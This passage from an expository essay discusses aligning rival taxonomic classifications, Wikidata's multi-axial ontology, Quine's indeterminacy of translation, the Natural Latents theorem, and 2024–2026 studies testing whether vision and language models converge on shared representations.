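The oldest and newest classifications, from 1889 and 2015, agree exactly on seven groups within the collection but use different names for all seven. A program that matched groups by name would miss all these agreements. From 1933 to 1979, most botanists drew coarser divisions.

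The coarsest classification, from 1968, treats the whole collection as one species. This creates a problem when aligning a series of classifications by comparing each with the next. The single species of 1968 includes every grass group from 1950 and every group from 1979, so comparing each of those classifications with the 1968 one doesn't show how a 1950 group relates to a 1979 group. Franz and colleagues therefore also compared 1950 with 1979 directly. They aligned 12 of the 55 possible pairs among the eleven classifications.

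### Wikidata's many hierarchies

Wikidata, a free database that volunteers edit, also holds several schemes at once, but more loosely. Its editors can divide the same top-level class, "entity", along several axes, including abstract or concrete, individual or collective, and observable or unobservable. Designers of other large databases often begin by dividing everything into exclusive categories, such as physical and abstract things, and then subdivide these. In *A Multi-Axial Mindset for Ontology Design*, Doğan and Patel-Schneider (2025) compare Wikidata's arrangement to Carnap's linguistic frameworks, since it lets several ways of organising things coexist without requiring anyone to decide which is fundamental.

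These axes mostly cut across each other and do not compete. A human being is both a concrete object and an individual, just as a playing card has both a suit and a rank. Editors can therefore add an axis without rearranging the others, and they can leave it unfinished. In July 2025, the distinction between abstract and concrete, which is supposed to apply to everything, covered only 168,728 of about 4.2 million classes, or 4%. Only 61 classes were placed on all five of the axes that Doğan and Patel-Schneider counted.

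Some axes are also not independent of each other. Wikidata divides triangles into equilateral and non-equilateral ones, and also into acute, right and obtuse ones, but all equilateral triangles are acute. The five relations describe this connection exactly. "Equilateral" is included in "acute" and excludes "right" and "obtuse", while "non-equilateral" overlaps "acute" and includes "right" and "obtuse". Someone would have to work out such relations for each pair of axes before a program could rely on them. This is probably not worth the trouble for most purposes, because nobody is trying to merge records of equilateral triangles with records of acute ones.

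### Is it worth the effort?

The most obvious objection to aligning classifications is that it takes so much work. *Transforming Expert Knowledge into Scalable Ontology via Large Language Models* describes manual alignment as fairly accurate but slow and small in scale.

The 2025 paper proposes using language models for this work instead. The primate alignment took about one expert judgement for each species in the 2005 edition. At that rate, comparing two lists of 11,000 birds would take about 11,000 judgements, although many would be trivial, and the next edition would require more.

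A second difficulty is that many users need one answer. A wildlife agency cannot protect a lemur under three classifications at once. Sterner, Witteveen and Franz (2020), in *Coordinating dissent as an alternative to consensus classification*, contrast their approach with that of Barry Smith and Werner Ceusters, who want biomedical databases to rest on agreement about what exists. Smith and Ceusters argue on practical grounds that if a database mixes statements about genes with statements about biologists' concepts of genes, a program may apply facts about DNA to a concept and draw absurd conclusions.

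Sterner and colleagues reply that biologists can agree on how to apply names without agreeing on the boundaries of the groups. They also warn that a single list may not represent a consensus, because database managers often build one by joining pieces of several classifications, and the result can contain claims that no expert accepts. In one of their examples, botanists have classified some rare orchids as one to three species, in four different genera. A data portal for the south-eastern United States sorts all its records by one of these classifications, so its users may draw false conclusions about the number of local populations. With an alignment, the portal could keep its preferred classification as the default and translate the records for anyone who uses another.

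Keeping both classifications seems to work well for people who study or exchange records. It helps an agency less, because someone still has to choose which groups to protect, but the agency can at least use the alignment to see what depends on that choice.

The relations also record disagreements without showing which classification is better supported. Franz and colleagues state that their aim is to represent changes in classification, not to judge which version is correct. A careless classification therefore gets the same treatment as a careful one. Wikidata's editors, by contrast, can mark a statement as preferred or deprecated. For example, its entry for the Earth gives an age of about 4.5 billion years and notes that Young Earth creationists dispute this figure. An alignment could include similar marks, but the evidence for them would have to come from outside it.

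The relations also do not measure how much two groups differ. "Included in" applies whether the narrower species contains 99% of the wider one or 1%. Variation of information would distinguish these cases, but it would not show which records can safely be merged, so the two methods complement each other.

### Current uses and language models

By 2020, several organisations were using at least part of the approach. According to Sterner and colleagues, the conservation group NatureServe was one of the first, Avibase had aligned published bird classifications, and the nature-recording site iNaturalist had adopted a partial version to help settle disputes among its users. An earlier analysis of 151 bird classifications shows why Avibase needs to align them. Only 11 of 19,260 combinations of a name and a meaning appeared in all of them, though this is a strict test, since a bird first described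 in 1950 could not appear in a list from 1886. *Agreeing to disagree* (Cheng, Franz and colleagues, 2017) presents the five relations as a way to reconcile taxonomies more generally.

Changing names also affect tests of AI models. A model that learned from older text may call the green treefrog *Hyla cinerea*, although its accepted name has been *Dryophytes cinereus* since 2016. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) therefore reports a second score that counts such synonyms as correct. But 75,315 names in GBIF's reference list each map to two or more accepted groups. For these names, a table of synonyms cannot determine which group the model's answer refers to, but a label giving the source of the name might.

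Language models could reduce the work of aligning classifications by suggesting relations for experts to check. *AgentMap* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that takes a concept from one database and looks for the same concept in another. If it finds none, it looks for the narrowest concept that includes the original. On a test with two medical vocabularies for parts of the body, the system was right about 96% of the concepts that had an exact match but only 35% of those that did not. The gap was also large on the other three tests.

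The lower figure is partly due to strict scoring. The researchers accepted only the immediate parent as correct, so a true answer one level higher would count as a mistake. They also used GPT-4.1-mini, a small and now dated model. A more basic limitation is that the system does not look for overlaps, the hardest relations to handle when merging data.

A logic program is a better choice than a language model for inferring further relations. *QSTRBench* (Cohn and Blackwell 2026) tested language models on RCC-5 and eight other systems of relations in space and time. A typical question gives the relation between *x* and *y* and between *y* and *z*, and asks which relations are possible between *x* and *z*. For example, if *x* is included in *y*, and *y* overlaps *z*, then *x* may be included in *z*, overlap it or exclude it. All the models did better than guessing, but none answered every question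 correctly. A solver such as the one in Euler/X can work through these cases exhaustively. It would also catch some of the false relations a language model suggests, but not one that is consistent with all the other relations.

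## When one learner's concepts can be translated into another's

The people who aligned the two primate lists could read both books, but a linguist who meets speakers of an unknown language has only their behaviour to go on. Quine (1960) argued in *Word and Object* that this behaviour is compatible with more than one translation.

### Gavagai

A rabbit runs past and a speaker calls out "Gavagai". A linguist guesses that this means "rabbit", and tests the guess by asking "Gavagai?" in different situations and noting when people agree. Quine called the situations that would prompt someone to agree or disagree with a sentence its stimulus meaning. Stimulus meaning is a good guide to what "Red" means, because people looking at the same thing nearly always agree about whether it is red, but a poor guide to "Bachelor", because the answer depends on what each speaker knows about the man in front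 of them.

"Gavagai" behaves much more like "Red", but its stimulus meaning still does not show what the word refers to. Whenever a rabbit is in view, so are a brief stage of its life and some of its undetached parts. The linguist might point to an ear, then to a foot, and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. A "yes" seems to rule out "rabbit part". But the linguist also has to translate "same", and if the native expression used for it means "belongs to the same animal as", the answer fits "rabbit part" too.

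According to Williams (2008), in *Gavagai again*, Quine claims that such schemes make no significant difference to which sentences come out true. Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor, among others, have proposed counterexamples. The odd schemes do need many adjustments. If a brown rabbit has a white tail, speakers will deny that they see a white gavagai, even though a white rabbit part is in view. A linguist who translates "gavagai" as "rabbit part" must then translate "white" as "part of a white animal". Bostrom, in *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy*, argues that indeterminacy is a matter of degree, and that the degree is probably not very high.

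### Two learners with the same predictions

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) assumes only that two learners share some predictions, whereas Davidson's interpreter had to assume mostly shared beliefs. Alice and Bob have each learned a probabilistic model of the same data, which comes in two parts, *x*₁ and *x*₂. Their models assign the same probabilities to the data, but Alice's uses a latent variable *A* and Bob's uses *B*. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that *A* is a function of *B*, whatever latent variable Bob uses.

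The answer involves two conditions:

- Mediation: the latent accounts for the whole connection between the parts, so that they are independent given its value. For Alice, P(*x*₁, *x*₂ | *A*) = P(*x*₁ | *A*) P(*x*₂ | *A*).
- Redundancy: each part is enough to recover the latent, so that *A* = *f*₁(*x*₁) = *f*₂(*x*₂).

Wentworth and Lorell assume that both learners' latents satisfy mediation. They call a latent that satisfies both mediation and redundancy a natural latent. For example, suppose someone looks through a pack that may have cards missing, shuffles it thoroughly and looks through it again. Either look shows which cards the pack contains. Once we know that, the order of the cards in the first look doesn't help us predict their order in the second. The set of cards in the pack is therefore a natural latent for the two looks.

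If Alice's latent *A* is natural, it is a function of Bob's latent *B*. Once we fix the value of *B*, the two parts are independent, so anything we compute from the first is independent of anything we compute from the second. But we can compute *A* from either part, so *A* is independent of itself, which is only possible if it is constant. So for each value of *B* there is just one possible value of *A*.

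The converse also holds. Bob could use *x*₁, the first part of the data, as his latent, because once we know *x*₁, learning *x*₂ gives us no more information about it. So if *A* is a function of every latent Bob could use, it must be a function of *x*₁ and, by the same reasoning, of *x*₂, which is the redundancy condition.

In this sense, no weaker conditions would give Alice her guarantee. But the converse depends on letting Bob use a very inefficient latent, a copy of half the data. If Alice knew that Bob preferred simple latents, she might be able to count on translating some concepts that are not natural.

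The theorem leaves Quine's question about reference open. A latent that records whether a rabbit is present always has the same value as one that records whether a rabbit stage is present, so each is a function of the other and they are interchangeable under the theorem. The theorem guarantees that Bob has the information Alice needs, but not that his word refers to what hers does. Alice still has to find out which of Bob's words carries the information.

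Real data rarely satisfy the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the failures in bits. The mediation error is the mutual information between the two parts that remains once we know *B*. The redundancy error is the largest uncertainty about *A* that either part leaves. They prove that

H(*A* | *B*) ≤ mediation error + 2 × redundancy error.

If both errors are small, *B* leaves little doubt about *A*.

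### Two batches of coin flips

Suppose Alice and Bob see two batches of 500 flips of one coin, and both begin by considering every bias equally likely. Alice's latent variable is the bias, the long-run proportion of heads. Given the bias, the batches are independent. Either batch is enough to estimate the bias to within about 0.02, since the standard error of a proportion near one half is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 500) ≈ 0.022.

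Even if Bob has never thought about bias, his latent must fix the proportion of heads to within a few hundredths. The proportions in the two batches typically differ by only about 0.03, and they are independent given Bob's latent. Two independent quantities can stay that close only if each is nearly fixed. The latent doesn't have to be more exact than that, because Bob could just remember how many heads there were in the first batch.

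No batch reveals every decimal place of the bias, so to apply the bound in bits we need a concept with a limited number of values, such as whether the first batch had more heads than tails. Wentworth and Lorell work through a similar example with batches of 1,000. The second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty, and the bound is about 0.12 bits. Smaller batches give these results:

| | 500 flips per batch | 2 flips per batch |
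|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the bias after a batch with equal heads and tails | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Initial uncertainty about whether the first batch had more heads than tails | 1 bit | 0.92 bits |
| Uncertainty after seeing the second batch | 0.08 bits | 0.77 bits |
| Most uncertainty that Bob's latent can leave, by the theorem | 0.16 bits | 1.55 bits |

With two flips per batch, the bound is larger than the initial uncertainty, so it guarantees nothing. If Bob's latent is the first batch and that batch was two heads, the bias has a 90% chance of lying between 0.37 and 0.98. Alice's concept of bias is a good one, but without it Bob can still predict everything she can.

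### Which concepts qualify

Wentworth and Lorell's main scientific example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. Any chunk of the gas gives nearly the same estimate of the temperature. Given the temperature, the molecules in one chunk are roughly independent of those in another, provided the chunks are not too close together, because molecules on one side of a boundary affect those on the other.

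A concept can satisfy the conditions for one division of the data and fail them for another. Suppose the data are all the votes in a national election that was not close. If we divide the votes at random, we can tell who won from either half, but if we divide them into north and south, we may not be able to tell from either half.

Many useful concepts meet only one of the two conditions. In the model of depression with two symptoms, severity makes insomnia and fatigue independent, but neither symptom reveals how severe the disorder is. Either song or DNA usually reveals whether a marsh wren is eastern or western, but song and DNA may also be related in other ways, for example if birds from one marsh share both a dialect and ancestors. Concepts that meet only one condition can still be translated in one direction, because the proof requires only that Alice's concept satisfy redundancy and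 Bob's satisfy mediation.

### One granularity or several

The theorem implies that, for a given division of the data into parts, any two natural latents are functions of each other and so have the same granularity. A natural latent is the coarsest latent that makes the parts independent and the finest one that can be recovered from each part alone.

Coarser concepts can also be translated. Any latent Bob uses for the pack of cards must determine the whole set of cards, and therefore the number of hearts. The number of hearts is not a natural latent, because two looks through the same pack have much more in common than the number of hearts.

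However, the theorem does not specify how to divide the data, and different divisions can yield legitimate concepts at different levels of detail. Suppose we flip 1,000 coins from one mint 1,000 times each. If we divide a single coin's flips into two batches, the natural latent is roughly that coin's bias. If we divide the coins into two groups, it is roughly how biases vary among the mint's coins.

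Other divisions of the data produce concepts that cut across each other. Suppose two dogs are each photographed on the same two beaches, the dogs and beaches were chosen independently, and each picture shows only the dog's breed and whether the beach is sandy or pebbly. If Alice divides the pictures by dog, her two parts share the beaches, while if Bob divides them by beach, his two parts share the dogs. They could agree on the probability of every set of pictures and still have natural latents that carry no information about each other. Wentworth and Lorell avoid this by assuming that the learners agree on how to divide the data. That is a substantial assumption, because choosing the division is part of choosing a conceptual scheme.

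### Different data and different goals

The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob agree on their predictions. If Bob were certain in advance that all coins are fair, the two batches would be independent in his model. He would need no latent, so Alice could not translate "bias" into anything he uses.

A learner who sees only part of the data is less of a problem. Someone who sees only the second batch of 500 flips can still estimate the bias, because the bias is redundant, meaning that either batch is enough to estimate it. But a learner who can work out a concept may still not use it. For example, a learner whose goal is to count flips has no reason to estimate the bias. *Interpretation as Linear Transformation* (Amornbunchornvej, 2025) models how concepts are lost between people, using a linear map from one person's values to another's. A concept is lost if the map sends it to zero. A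 tenant who cares about rent, light and quiet, for instance, cannot convey the appeal of a quiet flat to someone who considers only rent and light.

Concepts are easier to translate when the learners' goals differ less. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, study two learners that both learn which things tend to occur together but have different training objectives. In a simplified setting, they prove that with enough data the learners agree on which pairs of items are closer than others, but not on the distances. A fixed rule converts each learner's distances into the other's, so translation is still possible. Learning the order can take a great deal of data. In simulations with eight test items, none of 96 pairs of learners agreed on the full ranking of pairs by distance after 268 million examples, but 94 did after 17 billion.

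### Do neural networks converge?

Wentworth and Lorell cite evidence that neural networks largely learn the same internal representations in practice. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, 2024) argue that networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which they compare to Plato's ideal reality.

Huh and colleagues' best-known test uses 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. A vision model processes the pictures and a language model processes the captions. For each picture, they find the ten others that the vision model represents most similarly, and do the same for its caption in the language model. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common, which would be about 0.01 by chance. Better language models tended to score higher, but the highest score was only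 0.16, fewer than two neighbours in ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference. They also compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on more tasks had representations more similar to each other's.

They suggest that fewer representations can support many tasks than can support a few, that larger models are more likely to find the best one, and that training favours simple solutions. They also give a proof for an idealised world. There, a learner represents *a* and *b* as similar to the extent that they occur together more often than chance, measured by

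log[P(*a*, *b*) / (P(*a*) P(*b*))].

If every event has exactly one picture and one description, these values are the same for pictures and for words, so both learners learn the same similarities. Colours provide some support, since learners that used only how often colours occur together, in images or in text, arranged them much as CIELAB does.

Real pictures and descriptions do not correspond one to one. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that words may not convey the experience of a total solar eclipse, and that a sentence like "I believe in the freedom of speech" is hard to picture. They also expect their argument to fail for systems that do only one narrow task.

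### The retests of 2026

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that some similarity scores rise with network size even when there is no real similarity. Representations with more dimensions match better by chance, and deeper networks have more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. To correct for this, they shuffled the captions many times and counted only similarity above what the shuffled data produced.

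They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Language ability's correlation with a common measure of global similarity, which compares all the items at once, fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while its correlation with the overlap of nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which things are near each other, but not on an overall layout, and named this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

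In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) doubt that even the nearest neighbours agree in detail. In a collection of 1,024 pictures, a picture's ten nearest neighbours may be only loosely related to it, so the researchers enlarged the collection to 15 million. The overlap between a vision model's neighbours and a language model's fell from 0.135 to 0.008, which is still far above chance but less than one neighbour in a hundred. For a picture of a car, the nearest neighbours in the larger collection might be cars in the same pose for a vision model, and captions that mention the same make for a language model.

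Shi and colleagues point out that part of this fall comes from a harder test, because the ten nearest items in a larger collection are much more alike. When Koepke and colleagues instead compared the nearest 1% of items, the overlap hardly changed with the size of the collection. But the harder test does not explain the whole fall, since two vision models, or two language models, still had overlaps between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. Vision and language models therefore seem to share coarse categories but divide them up differently.

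Missing information explains some of the difference. Longer captions increased agreement between the two kinds of model, but the improvement levelled off at 100 to 250 words, well short of the agreement between models of the same kind. Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models and found that recent ones did not continue the 2024 trend on tests of reasoning and knowledge, though the trend partly continued on two older tests of language.

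The dispute over global structure is less settled. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) compared the minimum spanning trees that connect all the items. Better models shared more links, which looks like global agreement, but the trend weakened when links also had to be similar in length to count as shared. Shi and colleagues then found that about 88% of the shared links joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so the trees add little to the evidence from neighbours.

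Shi and colleagues also question the correction for chance. When they took the best match over all layers, the correction changed the correlation between global similarity and model size from 0.68 to −0.85 in one family of language models, but only from 0.93 to 0.89 in another. When they fixed the layers in advance and prepared the data as Huh and colleagues had, the correction did not change the direction of the trend in any of four families. Global convergence therefore remains possible. They attribute the conflicting results to differences in how strict the studies' standards were, since a pair of models can meet a weak standard while failing a strong one.

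### Similar neighbours and shared concepts

None of these scores directly measures whether one network's concepts are functions of another's. Suppose two networks both represent the breed and coat colour of four dogs: a brown poodle, a white poodle, a brown terrier and a white terrier. If the first network places breeds further apart than colours, and the second places colours further apart than breeds, the brown poodle's nearest neighbour is the white poodle in the first and the brown terrier in the second. No dog has the same nearest neighbour in both networks, but each network's representation can be reconstructed from the other's. Low overlap is therefore weak evidence that the concepts can't be translated.

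Attempts to connect networks are more relevant. Huh and colleagues describe earlier work in which a single linear map from a vision model into a language model was enough to caption pictures and answer questions about them well. This is evidence that much of the vision model's information translates, at least as much as those tasks require.

High similarity can also be misleading. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models with random weights were more similar to each other than trained models were, so much of the similarity comes from shared architecture. Shuffling would not remove this effect, because untrained networks that receive the same text can still preserve some of its patterns. The effect is less of a concern when comparing pictures with captions, because the networks receive quite different inputs.

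Even complete agreement between networks would not establish realism about kinds. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from similar representations. The networks in these studies learned largely from pictures people chose to take and sentences people chose to write, so they may agree partly because their training data reflects the same human interests. Franklin-Hall's test is whether kinds would also serve inquirers with other aims. To apply it, researchers would have to compare networks trained on data that people had not selected for their own purposes.
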